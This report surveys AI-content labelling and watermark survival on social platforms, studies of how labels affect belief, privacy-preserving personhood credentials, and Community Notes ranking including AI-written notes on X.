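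When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their posts, most of the marks were gone. The marks that survived were probably watermarks, which Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools could still detect. Only TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label into the downloaded file. Losing the marks matters because people often save a video from one app and post it on another, which then has to identify it as AI-generated again.

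The marking duty has applied to older AI systems only since 2 December, so more files may carry marks now than in September. The extra marks will help viewers only on platforms that read them.

### Fakes in ordinary feeds

Test uploads are the easy case, because nobody has tried to remove the marks. Rijsbosch and colleagues instead studied other people's posts. They collected 10,722 in late August by searching for words such as "war", "police" and "migrants", along with some terms about AI, and examined a random 500 by hand. The 400 of these that came from searches on sensitive subjects included 43 deepfakes, and 14 of those (33%) had a platform's AI label. The deepfakes in the sample had a median of 160,000 views.

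The sample of 43 posts is small, and some of the posts were years old. The researchers also counted only posts with clear visible signs of fabrication, so they probably missed the best fakes. In five cases, a platform had put an AI label on a post that the researchers couldn't identify as artificial. Automatic labels can therefore help viewers recognize AI content that even a careful expert would miss.

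Labelling was rarer in an earlier measurement. For Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe*, professional fact-checkers assessed posts from October 2025 in France, Spain, Poland and Slovakia. Only 16.5% of the AI-generated misinformation they found had a visible label.

Labels can also be hard to see. In the larger collection by Rijsbosch and colleagues, 40% of Instagram's AI labels and 18% of YouTube's appeared only in the post's description. In fourteen posts from the hand-checked sample, the only disclosure in the picture was a small Gemini symbol in the corner, which means little to someone who doesn't know Google's logo.

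Suspicious viewers who check for themselves may not get far either. In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS looked for public detection tools from 13 large providers of generative AI. Seven didn't appear to have one. Of the other six, only one had a tool that recognised every test image its own AI had made.

### Why platforms drop the records

Some of the deletion is routine, because platforms convert uploads into smaller versions for different screens and connections, and these no longer match the manifest's hash. Deleting metadata also protects people who don't realise that a photograph can contain the coordinates of their home. But a platform could check the manifest before converting the file and then sign a new record for the smaller version, much as editing software does after a crop. TikTok's labelled downloads suggest that attaching a new record is practical even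 on a very large platform.

The commercial incentives are mixed. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. A platform that does this gets the information without the drawbacks of showing it to users.

AI labels may reduce engagement with content. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite two studies suggesting they could, while Tubefilter (2026) quotes two from 2025 that found little or no change. Even the possibility of losing engagement gives creators a reason not to disclose their use of AI. Their disclosure matters because they added about 40% of the AI labels that Rijsbosch and colleagues found on Instagram and TikTok.

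Wrong labels are another problem. A photographer whose real picture gets an AI label may lose credibility or work, and *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, with a way to appeal. YouTube now lets creators remove labels applied by its new internal detection system, but not labels based on more reliable signals. This seems sensible, though it also lets a dishonest creator remove a correct label.

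Platforms also have reasons to keep the marks. Marks help them limit low-quality AI posts that annoy users, and regulators increasingly expect labels, even though EU law doesn't strictly require platforms to add them. In June 2025, Meta's own Oversight Board, which reviews its moderation decisions, called it "incoherent and unjustifiable" that Meta didn't automatically label every copy of the same manipulated media, as Euronews (2025) reported.

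Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at Berkeley, told Indicator in 2025 that disclosure "is not the highest priority for platforms". The progress since then suggests that the early failure was due more to low priority than to technical difficulty.

### What labels do to belief

An AI label describes how someone made a picture, while a reader usually wants to know whether the story is true. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, designed an experiment to separate the two. They showed 1,354 people 24 simulated social media posts, six of each of these kinds:

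- a true claim with a human-made picture, such as an attempt to save ballots from arson in Washington state
- a false claim with a human-made picture, such as an unknown species seen in Chernobyl
- a true claim with an AI picture, such as Lady Gaga joining a television series
- a false claim with an AI picture, such as a migrant mob storming a hospital in Birmingham.

One group saw no labels, and a second saw a label on every AI picture. For another group, one in three posts of each kind was mislabelled, so some AI pictures had no label and some human-made ones did. Participants said whether they believed each claim and how confident they were.

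Labels reduced belief in false claims with AI pictures, as lawmakers hope. But participants also became more likely to believe false claims with human-made pictures, and more hesitant about true claims with labelled AI pictures. Höltervennhoff and colleagues interpret this as overreliance on the labels. People seem to have used the label to judge whether the claim was true, though it only described the picture.

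Most earlier experiments couldn't have detected this. For example, Wittenberg and colleagues found that several kinds of label reduced belief in AI images, but every image they used was both AI-made and misleading, so any increase in suspicion counted as a success.

The extra trust in unlabelled posts resembles the implied truth effect, a known side effect of fact-checking. When platforms put warnings on only some false stories, people find the stories without warnings more credible, perhaps because they assume someone has checked them. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), this effect persists even after researchers explain to participants how the labelling works. Some of the AI-label studies that Rijsbosch and colleagues review also found more belief in misleading AI content that had not been labelled.

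Even when people notice a warning, it may not undo the effect of a fake. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) describes a recent experiment in which people kept relying on information from a deepfake video after learning that the video was fictional. Höltervennhoff and colleagues summarise two other studies of video warnings, which found that the warnings made people more sceptical of both real and fake videos because they couldn't tell them apart.

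The evidence on sharing is less consistent. Warning people that a claim is disputed modestly reduces their intention to share it. RMIT cites studies in which labels that mention only AI made people less willing to share articles, but an experiment by Li and Yang found that such labels had no significant effect on sharing or perceived accuracy.

### The cost to accurate news

A newsroom that discloses its use of AI will probably lose some trust. Altay and Gilardi tested AI labels on headlines and found that the labels lowered trust even when the headline was true or written by a person. Participants took the label to mean that AI had written the whole article, so a newspaper that used AI only to suggest a headline could lose trust for something it hadn't done.

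*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) confirmed part of this with a nationally representative sample of British adults, which gives better evidence than the volunteer panels many experiments use. An AI label made information seem less accurate but had limited other effects. The results were similar for balanced and one-sided text.

The penalty extends beyond news. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 preregistered experiments, with more than 3,000 participants, in which disclosing AI use reduced trust in the person who disclosed it, whether or not participants already suspected it. This creates a perverse incentive to hide AI use, because people who hide it keep that trust until someone finds out.

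The size of the penalty may depend on what other writing people think they are seeing. Jakesch and colleagues showed participants identical Airbnb host profiles, all written by humans, and attributed some to AI. Trust in those profiles fell only when participants believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI writing. Most social feeds now mix the two. If nearly everything came to involve AI, the label might carry less stigma, but readers would also learn less from it.

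### "Made with AI" and "may mislead"

A label can describe the process ("made with AI") or the likely harm ("may mislead"), and people interpret the two differently. In research by Epstein and colleagues, participants correctly associated "AI generated" with AI content but took "manipulated" and "deepfake" to mean that someone intended to deceive them. YouTube's phrase "Altered or synthetic content" may therefore lead some viewers to suspect dishonesty and leave others unaware that AI was involved.

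Process labels are much easier to automate than harm labels because software can read a mark without understanding the post. But they treat a harmless AI illustration and a fabricated riot the same way. Harm labels address what readers care about, but they require someone to decide that a post is misleading, and marking was supposed to avoid such slow and disputed judgments. A platform could reasonably put process labels on everything with a reliable mark and reserve harm warnings for fakes that a fact-checker has examined. The implied truth effect would still apply to posts the fact-checkers hadn't reached.

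Gamage and colleagues compared ten AI labels that differed in colour, wording, position and detail. All ten made people think that AI had generated or edited the content, but people trusted some designs more than others.

### Do people understand signed records?

Viewers have more to interpret in Content Credentials than in an AI label, because the credentials present a file's history rather than a single fact. Research on how people understand them is fairly limited. Before their experiment, Höltervennhoff and colleagues held five online discussions with 18 people from Europe and the United States. Few participants thought of metadata as a way to identify AI pictures, and many assumed that platforms used detection software. After the researchers explained the options, many preferred metadata, but some were surprised at how easily it can disappear. A few hadn't realised that a real photograph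 could get an AI label by mistake.

A sample of eighteen people is too small to show how common these misunderstandings are. But they were mostly comfortable with AI, so the general public probably doesn't understand the system any better.

In a 2023 experiment that Rijsbosch and colleagues cite, Feng and colleagues added provenance details to posts in a simulated feed. The details helped people doubt deceptive pictures, but incomplete or invalid records sometimes made them disbelieve honest ones. Newsroom software and social networks regularly produce such records by accident.

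Designers don't yet have settled rules for showing viewers where content came from and how it was changed. Young and colleagues noted in February 2026 that no guidance existed on how the security of the device or program that signed a file should affect what viewers see. Files signed by a compromised phone and by a well-protected server could therefore carry the same reassuring badge. According to RMIT, WITNESS wants labels to record the content's origin and what people did to it. That would help investigators, but a casual viewer may need something much simpler.

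### Putting the two halves together

Labelling more AI content won't by itself make labels effective, because much false content doesn't involve AI. Science Feedback found AI-generated material in 24% of misinformation posts on TikTok and 7% on Facebook. If TikTok labelled every AI post, 76 of every 100 misinformation posts would still have no label, and the missing label might make some of them look more credible.

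As a rough calculation, suppose that a label lowers belief in a false post by *a* points, that the absence of a label raises belief in every other false post by *b* points, and that all posts get the same number of views. With perfect labelling on TikTok, total belief in falsehoods falls only if 24*a* is greater than 76*b*, so *a* has to be more than three times *b*. If TikTok labels only a third of its AI posts, the required ratio rises to between 11 and 12. On Facebook it would be about 13 even with perfect labelling.

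This doesn't show that labels backfire. The side effect is probably weak where labels are rare, because people who hardly ever see a label have little reason to draw conclusions from its absence. In the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, the group that saw correct labelling saw labels on half of the posts, and the researchers had told participants to look for false claims. The side effect could therefore grow as platforms label more posts.

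The experiments also can't show what happens after months of use. People might learn that a label doesn't mean "false", which would reduce the harm to accurate posts. They might equally stop noticing labels, as people do with cookie notices, or lose trust in them after seeing obvious labelling mistakes. Several participants in the group discussions expected to lose trust in this way. The posts in the main experiment were static, with no likes, comments or sharing, and participants couldn't scroll past them.

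In the long chatbot trial by Velez and colleagues, persuasion had far less effect in ordinary use than in one staged conversation, which is a reason for caution about results from staged studies. The benefits and side effects of labels may likewise be smaller on platforms than in the laboratory. Platforms could measure both by varying the labels that randomly chosen users see for several months and then asking those users which stories they believe.

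## How can a website confirm that a user is human without learning who it is?

A website can ask for a personhood credential, which proves that its holder is a real person without revealing anything else about them. The cryptography is fairly mature. The harder problems are checking each person once, when they enrol, and dealing with people who later lose their credential or rent it out.

Watermarks and labels can't confirm that a user is human, because they only describe content. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of AI-run accounts that only repost what real people have written. These posts contain no AI-generated text to mark, but the accounts give a false impression of how many people agree with them.

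### Why older tests fail

Since the early 2000s, websites have used CAPTCHAs, puzzles such as distorted letters that people could read but software couldn't. By 2024, AI could solve some of them. Even before that, bot operators could pay people a fraction of a cent to solve each one. CAPTCHAs were only meant to make abuse unprofitable, and cheap AI undermines even that. Harder puzzles would block many people as well as bots.

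Some websites look at behaviour instead, such as how a visitor moves the mouse. AI agents can learn to imitate this, and a stricter filter blocks more real people.

Other checks require something a person is likely to own, such as a phone number, bank card or identity document. But anyone can get virtual phone numbers and bank cards in bulk. AI can fake a selfie of someone holding a driving licence, and criminals can buy photographs of real people holding their passports. An identity check also reveals far more about the user than the website needs.

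None of these methods reliably limits how many accounts one operator can run. When the US Federal Communications Commission asked for public comments on its internet rules in 2017, bots submitted nearly 18 million. Security researchers call it a Sybil attack when one party poses as many. The AI swarms described earlier would be a more convincing version.

### One per person, and no tracing

Adler and colleagues set two requirements for a personhood credential:

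- **Credential limit.** Each issuer gives a person at most one credential, and either rechecks holders or lets credentials expire.
- **Unlinkable pseudonymity.** Each website knows the user by a different pseudonym, and nobody can connect the pseudonyms, even if the issuer and the websites pool their records.

The limit applies to each issuer separately, and Adler and colleagues want several issuers so that no single one controls access. If a website accepts credentials from three issuers, one person can open three accounts. This is tolerable because an operator who wants 10,000 accounts still needs credentials from at least 3,334 people.

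The proposal assumes that AI can't appear in person or break strong cryptography. The second assumption looks less safe after the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in December, though it is unclear whether they affect credential systems. Forged credentials would be unusually hard to remove because the system deliberately hides which credential belongs to which account.

### How the credential works

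An issuer first has to make sure that a person hasn't already enrolled. It can check a document that is hard to get twice, such as a passport, or measure part of the body, such as the iris, and compare the measurement with those of earlier applicants. It can also let existing members vouch for newcomers. Vouching is good evidence that someone exists, but weaker evidence that they haven't already joined through another circle of friends.

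The rest could work like this, in a design that Adler and colleagues sketch:

1. The user's phone creates a long random secret (a private key) and a matching public key.
2. The issuer checks the user's passport, records that someone has enrolled with it, and adds the public key to a list of valid credentials. It doesn't need to record which key goes with which passport. In a related design, the issuer signs the secret without seeing it.
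3. When a website asks for proof, the phone shows that it holds the secret for one of the keys on the list, without revealing which key.
4. The phone also sends a code computed from the secret and the website's name, and proves that it computed the code correctly.

Steps 3 and 4 use a zero-knowledge proof, a procedure that convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a common illustration, Ana wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls, one red and one green, are different colours. The friend hides the balls, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again, and Ana says whether they were swapped. If the balls were identical, she would have to guess, and would be right 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers, the friend can be confident that the colours differ but still doesn't know which ball is red.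 A credential uses calculations on keys instead of balls.

The code in step 4 is a hash, the same kind of one-way fingerprint that timestamps use:

code = H(secret, website name)

A given secret and website always produce the same code, and nobody can work out the secret from the code. Suppose Ana uses her credential on a discussion forum and a second-hand marketplace.

| What Ana does | Code the website receives | Result |
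|---|---|---|
| Joins the forum | 7c1e… | The forum opens an account |
| Joins the marketplace | d940… | The marketplace opens an account |
| Tries to join the forum again under another name | 7c1e… | The forum finds the code in its records and refuses |

Ana can't make up a new code for the forum, because the accompanying proof would fail. She can't get a second credential from the same issuer either, because her passport is already in its records. If the forum bans her, it can block 7c1e… without affecting her marketplace account. If the two websites compare records, they find two unrelated codes. The issuer can't help them match the codes, because it never had her secret.

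The secret has to be random. If the phone used a nine-digit passport number instead, anyone could run all one billion possible numbers through the hash and look for a match.

Lost phones are a weak point. If the issuer kept no link between Ana and her key, it doesn't know which key to cancel. If it gives her a new one, she gets a new code on every website, and so would a troll who pretended to lose a phone to escape a ban. Adler and colleagues suggest backup codes, or credentials that expire quickly so that a lost one matters less. But if each renewal comes with a new secret, quick expiry would also let banned users return with new codes.

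### Existing systems in late 2026

| System | How it limits duplicates | What a website can learn |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Identity Wallet | Government records | The details the user shares |
| Estonian ID card | Government records | Which cardholder is acting |
| World ID | Iris scan | In principle, only that the holder is a distinct person |
| Paid or phone-verified accounts | Bank cards or phone numbers, both easy to multiply | Payment or contact details |

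The EU Digital Identity Wallet is a phone app that stores official documents and confirms details from them. Using it is voluntary and generally free, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*. Every member state must offer one by 24 December 2026, two years after the first detailed rules took effect.

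Most countries will miss that deadline. Early in 2026 the EU's cybersecurity agency wrote that nobody had yet deployed or certified a wallet (Biometric Update, *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets*). By mid-September only three of the 27 countries had delivered one (Euronews, *EU digital wallet*, 2026). Germany plans to launch its wallet on 2 January with around 40 partners (Liang, *Germany unveils national EUDI wallet ‘d-you’*, 2026).

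On 2 December the Latvian official Gatis Ozols said that practically no country would be on time. Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) adds that the European Commission was still developing the certification requirements. Ozols may not have been counting uncertified wallets, which would explain the difference from Euronews' three. The Council of the EU had nevertheless rated the wallet the only one of 42 digital policy recommendations to show significant progress.

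Poor privacy protection may be a more serious problem than a delay. Digital rights groups warn that the safeguards aren't ready and that the wallet could make Europeans easier to track, according to Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026). A wallet that gives every website the same document number could limit people to one account each, but it would fail the second requirement because websites could compare their records. A wallet that used zero-knowledge proofs and a separate code for each website could meet both requirements.

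Most existing national identity systems are designed to show who someone is. Estonia's card lets people sign contracts online, so it has to show who signed. India's Aadhaar identifies people by their biometrics, and private companies must apply to the government before using it for checks. British Columbia, Canada, issues a "Person Credential" that Adler and colleagues consider much closer to their proposal.

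World ID is the best-known private system. Its developer, Tools for Humanity, scans people's irises with a device called the Orb and stores an identifier on their phones. The project launched in 2023 with the goal of verifying a billion people. It announced 6 million sign-ups in July 2024 and had verified almost 18 million people by April 2026, according to the Ukrainian outlet InternetUA (2026), which cites Business Insider. That is less than 2% of the goal, and at that pace reaching a billion would take more than a century.

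InternetUA suggests that people may be reluctant to hand over biometric data, which they must do in person at an Orb. Several countries have investigated the company behind the Orb or temporarily banned its work over privacy and security concerns. In June 2026 the company began laying off staff, after its chief information security officer and its head of legal and privacy matters had left. It didn't explain the layoffs in detail.

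World has still kept expanding. Tinder users who have had an Orb scan can get a profile badge, and Zoom and DocuSign have added World's checks. These deals could make the ID more useful to people who already have one, but too few people still do. The World Foundation raised 52.5 million dollars in July, according to PYMNTS's *World Foundation Raises $52 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions* (2026). In September, World published free software for making zero-knowledge proofs on phones, as McConvey (2026) reported in *World releases open-source toolkit for privacy-preserving identity proofs*.

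Most platforms still rely on phone numbers, payments or identity documents. Elon Musk said Twitter's paid subscriptions were partly meant to fight bots. A fee makes a large network of accounts more expensive, but it also burdens poorer users, and scammers who make enough money can still pay it. Full identity checks make more sense where the public has a reason to know who is behind a message, as with Taiwan's checks on advertisers.

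### AI agents that act for a person

A website's operators may accept AI agents but still want to know whether a real person is responsible for each one. Adler and colleagues describe a fraud in which an agent is openly AI but claims to represent a customer who doesn't exist. On an auction site, for example, one buyer could send a dozen agents to make very low offers, so that the seller loses confidence in the price.

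With a personhood credential, an agent could present a proof from its user. The auction site would receive the same code from all twelve agents and could treat them as one bidder. The site could also suspend that code if an agent broke the rules. But the credential wouldn't reveal the user's name, so a seller who lost money couldn't use it to find someone to sue. Larger transactions would need something closer to a full identity check.

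*Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore et al., 2026) proposes that agents send each website a standard declaration of what they are, whom they represent and what they want. Websites could then limit how many requests an agent makes instead of blocking it. Cloudflare, an internet company that handles over 16% of global traffic, has blocked AI crawlers by default since July 2025. A declaration alone is easy to fake, and naming the user would end their anonymity. A personhood proof could avoid both problems because it is hard to fake and contains no name.

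Companies already sell something similar. Singal (2026) reported in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* that World's new tools for banks include checks on AI agents.

Someone can open an account with a valid credential and then let an AI agent run it. The credential shows that a person enrolled and can lose the account, but not that a person is typing. A dating site that bans AI conversation would still have to look for suspicious behaviour, such as a user who is online at every hour of the day.

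### When a reporter needs to know who is calling

A personhood credential linked to a phone call would partly solve the problem cloned voices create for journalists. It could show that a real person had authorised the call, which would make it harder for one operator to flood a newsroom with invented witnesses. It could also help honest callers. Adler and colleagues imagine a man who lost his speech and now talks through an AI copy of his voice, but phone systems keep rejecting him as a likely scammer.

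But the credential wouldn't show that the caller is who they claim to be. The criminals behind the fake video meeting in Hong Kong could each have held a valid one, since they were people. A reporter who hears from a supposed ministry official needs proof that the caller works at the ministry, or has to call back on a number from an independent source. Adler and colleagues say that people could combine personhood credentials with others that prove a single fact, such as where they live. An employer could likewise issue one showing that someone works there.

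Anonymous sources could benefit more. A newsroom's tip line would receive the same code each time a particular source got in touch, so a reporter could tell that today's message came from the person who sent accurate documents last month, without knowing their name. This works only if the source keeps control of the phone.

### People without a credential

About 850 million people have no official identity document, and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity they can use online. Refugees may struggle to get a credential or to keep one when they move. Older people, whom scammers often target, may find the extra step confusing.

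Adler and colleagues reply that different issuers can serve different groups. For example, a biometric issuer could enrol people who have no identity documents, since nearly everyone has an iris or a fingerprint. They also suggest that websites ask for credentials only for extra features and keep the basic service open to everyone. Some people who can't use today's identity checks might also gain access to services for the first time.

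The reply is reasonable for a shop or a game but less convincing for political discussion, where the most useful extra feature is being heard. If a network promotes verified accounts, people without credentials can still post, but fewer people will see what they write.

### Rented, stolen and invented credentials

The workers who now solve CAPTCHAs for bots could rent out their credentials instead. Adler and colleagues expect such "authentication farms" to appear wherever a website lets one credential open unlimited accounts. If the website limits each credential to one account, the operator needs to rent another credential for every additional account and can't reuse a credential there after a ban. People also have more to lose by renting out a credential they can't easily replace. Expiry and repeat checks reduce the value of stolen credentials.

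This should make a fake crowd cost much more than solved puzzles do, though it is hard to say how much more. Someone who has never used a particular forum gives up very little by renting out their one place on it, and because websites can't compare codes, nobody would notice if the same person did this on fifty sites. So the credential is probably better at stopping cheap spam than at stopping a government that can pay for rentals.

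A government that issues credentials could create them for invented people, without having to rent any from real ones. Adler and colleagues recommend outside audits to catch dishonest issuers. If the list of public keys is open, anyone can also count the keys, and finding more keys than the country has residents would reveal the fraud. A few thousand invented people in a large country would be much harder to detect.

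### Control by governments and companies

Whoever issues credentials can refuse to give them to someone. A hostile government could deny them to dissidents or ban the equipment that a foreign issuer needs. Large websites would have power too, because they would choose which issuers to accept, and users they banned would find it much harder to return. The system is meant to make bans harder to evade, but this would also affect users who broke a rule by accident or whom a moderator treated unfairly.

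Adler and colleagues propose several protections, including competition between issuers, public code, audits and a right to have one's data deleted. They also suggest that a consortium could govern issuers, much as the non-profit organisation ICANN coordinates internet names. Competition may be the weakest of these protections, because each issuer has to enrol millions of people before websites have a reason to use it, and World had enrolled only 18 million after three years. In many countries, people may realistically have to choose between the government and one or two companies.

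Commercial interests complicate matters further. Sam Altman co-founded Tools for Humanity and also runs OpenAI, whose products add to the demand for proof of humanity. World also has its own cryptocurrency, and Adler and colleagues warn that such tokens can create complicated financial ties between issuers and users. (Adler and Hitzig themselves worked at OpenAI when they published the proposal, which explicitly doesn't endorse World.)

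The stakes would be higher if people needed a credential to earn a living. In *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, McGurk and Khachaturov (2026) expect buyers to pay more for some verifiably human work. They want the proof to be portable and auditable, and to protect workers' bargaining power.

### Anonymous speech

People may speak less freely if they merely suspect that someone can trace a credential to them, and few users can check the cryptography themselves. Speech from unverified users could also lose credibility. Officials might dismiss a genuine witness as a probable bot, as politicians now dismiss genuine recordings as deepfakes.

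The credential also does not prevent ordinary tracking. A website can still recognise a visitor's browser or record their internet address, and data brokers can combine these clues.

The per-website code becomes dangerous if the police seize a user's phone and extract the secret, because they can then compute the user's code for any website and look for it in that website's records. The same code that stops Ana from opening a second forum account would prove which posts were hers. A forum could reduce the risk by deleting its codes, but then it couldn't enforce bans or stop people from signing up twice. A dissident may be safer using an ordinary account under a false name.

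The designers' best reply is that the alternative could be worse, because many websites will start asking for passports if AI accounts overwhelm them. Some governments would welcome that. In 2024 Chinese authorities proposed a national system that would link people's online activity to their legal identities. Adler and colleagues want governments to identify services where a personhood credential could replace an identity check. Users would gain privacy there, but they would lose some if websites demanded credentials where no proof is needed today.

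## Can feeds and crowd-written notes be designed to resist manipulation?

Even if every account belonged to a real person, software would still determine which posts each user sees first. Two kinds of redesign are meant to make that software harder to exploit. One shows a correction under a post only if people who usually disagree with each other approve of it. These notes cut further reposts by roughly half, but most proposed notes never appear, many arrive late, and organised raters can get them taken down. The other changes the order of posts in the feed. In a short experiment, this made people slightly warmer towards political opponents.

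### How engagement ranking works

Most large social feeds put first the posts that a user is most likely to react to. The software estimates the chance of each reaction, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

Suppose a feed gives a like a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10 (invented numbers). A careful news report that 4% of viewers would like and 0.2% would reply to scores 0.06. A provocative post that 3% would like and 1% would reply to scores 0.13, so the feed ranks it higher. The formula that Twitter published in 2023 also gave a high weight to negative feedback such as "not interested in this tweet", which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University considers a good feature. Platforms change their weights often.

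Such a formula doesn't measure how much work went into a post or whether it is true, which benefits anyone who can produce posts in bulk. If one post in a thousand takes off, a person who writes five a day will wait more than six months on average for a success, while an AI system that writes 5,000 a day will have about five every day. The failures do the operator almost no harm, because the feed shows them to few people, and the operator can learn from the successes what to make next. AI accounts can also supply some of the early likes and replies.

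### Ranking by agreement across camps

Bridging-based ranking rewards posts that appeal to people on opposing sides. In a simple example from *Bridging Systems* (2023), by Aviv Ovadya and Luke Thorburn, the post that members of both political parties like ranks first and the most divisive post ranks last. Under this system, an operator would gain little by flooding one side with material it already agrees with.

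The best-known application is Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter, which ranks corrections instead of posts. Volunteers write short notes on posts they think are misleading, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, named after the project's original title, set out the formula that picks the winners:

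predicted rating = μ + user intercept + note intercept + (user factor × note factor)

- μ (mu) is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
- The user intercept is how lenient a particular rater is.
- The user factor and the note factor are numbers for the viewpoint of the rater and of the note. If they have the same sign, the predicted rating goes up.
- The note intercept is the helpfulness left over once the other terms have explained what they can.

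The software infers the factors by finding the values that best reproduce past ratings. It uses no labels for who is on the left or right. It also penalises large values, and penalises intercepts five times as heavily as factors, so it explains ratings by shared viewpoint first and by the note's quality only when viewpoint is not enough.

X's basic rule is to publish a note if its intercept is above 0.40 and its note factor is between −0.5 and 0.5, according to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025). The intercept threshold was the same in 2022.

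Here is how the formula treats three notes with ten ratings each. In this example, μ is 0.2, all raters are equally lenient (a user intercept of 0), and right-leaning raters have a factor of +1 and left-leaning raters −1. "Helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0.

| Note | Ratings | Note intercept | Note factor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Five raters from each camp, all "helpful" | 0.79 | 0 | Published |
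| B | Ten right-leaning raters, all "helpful" | 0.13 | 0.67 | Not published |
| C | Five right-leaning "helpful", five left-leaning "not helpful" | 0.30 | 0.50 | Not published |

Notes A and B both have perfect ratings, so a simple vote would score them equally. Note B's ratings are 0.8 above μ, and because the penalties are unequal, the software attributes about five-sixths of that difference to politics.

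The formula seems to choose better notes than voting. Twitter's earlier rule accepted any note that at least 84% of raters called helpful. In a survey experiment by Wojcik and colleagues, notes chosen under that rule made people 22% less likely to agree with a misleading post, while notes chosen by the new kind of formula made them 41% less likely. Republicans in particular found the new selection more helpful.

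### What notes do to the posts they correct

Twitter tested crowd-written notes by showing them to some randomly chosen users and not to others. Those who saw a note were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost the post it was attached to. This test can't measure the further effect on people who never see the post because those users didn't pass it on.

Two later studies followed whole posts instead. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked 40,078 posts from spring 2023, of which 6,757 received a published note. They compared each post that received one with a weighted average of posts that had followed the same path until the note appeared, but whose own proposed notes were never published. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading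 posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, used a larger set of posts, from October 2022 to June 2024, and matched posts that received a published note with similar posts that did not.

| Measure | Change after the note appeared | Change in the post's total |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts (Chuai and colleagues) | −61% | −15% |
| Reposts (Slaughter and colleagues) | −46% | −12% |
| Likes (Slaughter and colleagues) | −44% | −13% |
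| Replies (Slaughter and colleagues) | −22% | −7% |
| Views (Slaughter and colleagues) | −14% | −6% |

Total reposts fall much less because notes come late. In data from Chuai and colleagues, half of the noted posts got their note more than 18 hours after posting, but a typical noted post got half of the reposts from its first 36 hours within about six hours. They estimate that notes appearing two hours after posting would have cut total reposts by 52%. They found no statistically significant effect on the total for notes appearing after 24 hours. Notes also worked less well on political posts and on posts from accounts with many followers, where they would probably matter most.

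Some users delete their post once a note appears. Chuai and colleagues found that a note raised the odds of deletion by 94%. Researchers at the University of Rochester found that posts with public notes were 32% more likely to be deleted than posts whose notes stayed private. Deletion stops a false post from spreading, but it also removes the correction, so people who saw the post earlier may never learn that it was wrong. Meta's *Community Notes* describes a partial remedy on Meta's own platforms, which notify some of the people who reposted or commented on a post before it got a note.

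Most notes never reach the public. Truong and colleagues cite a count in which only 8.3% of the notes submitted to X between January 2021 and January 2025 were published, and another study in which 74% of misleading posts with an accurate note never displayed it. Meta reported publishing about 6% of its notes. Emergencies seem especially difficult. ISD, a research organisation that studies disinformation, sampled widely shared false claims on X during Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024. Only 10% received a visible note, and those notes took an average of 46 hours to appear. Notes that slow would have done little about the rumours that preceded the Southport riots.

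### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI systems that write notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written from inside the company, describes the several stages of the approval process.

1. A new AI writer practises on posts that users have flagged. Software checks its 50 most recent notes for working links, for abuse, and for whether they address the post's claims without adding opinions.
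2. If it passes, it can submit notes to human raters, who see that AI wrote them.
3. The usual formula decides from the human ratings whether to publish each note.
4. The writer's daily allowance depends on its record. Its success score is the share of its notes that raters accept minus the share they reject. A score of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500.

X's own system, the Community Writer, soon dominated. It runs on versions of X's Grok model, has no more access than outside developers, and withdraws notes when early ratings look bad. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those published, but took up only 22% of raters' work. Published notes per day, from humans and AI together, rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. Much of this increase seems to add to human-written notes rather than replace them, since 42% of posts with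 a published note had attracted no human-written proposal.

Outside researchers broadly confirm that raters like AI notes. The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a think tank's study of data up to March 2026, found that X published 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months, and X published a smaller share of its notes (13%) than of human notes on the same posts (18%). But the human notes had usually been written first and collected more ratings, because X gave AI writers access to a post only after enough users had flagged it. Individual raters across the political spectrum judged the AI notes more favourably, though the advantage was smallest on the right. The AI notes also scored slightly higher when Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on a post.

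The AI note writer did best on posts about health and conspiracy theories, where good sources are easy to find. It had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, which weakens the hope that notes will make up for missing watermarks and labels.

Even when AI writes notes faster, they still have to wait for ratings. The R Street Institute found that notes that got a verdict waited a median of about six hours for it, whether a human or an AI had written them. A misleading post collects half of its reposts in roughly that time. Each note needs about ten ratings in practice, and volunteers' time is limited, so a flood of AI posts answered by a flood of AI notes could leave even more notes waiting. X is selective about which notes it asks people to rate. In February 2026, it also introduced Collaborative Notes, in which Grok drafts a note and contributors improve it with ratings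 and suggestions (*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, 2026). Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes a system of notes across the whole web that would publish some notes based on an AI's prediction that readers will approve of them.

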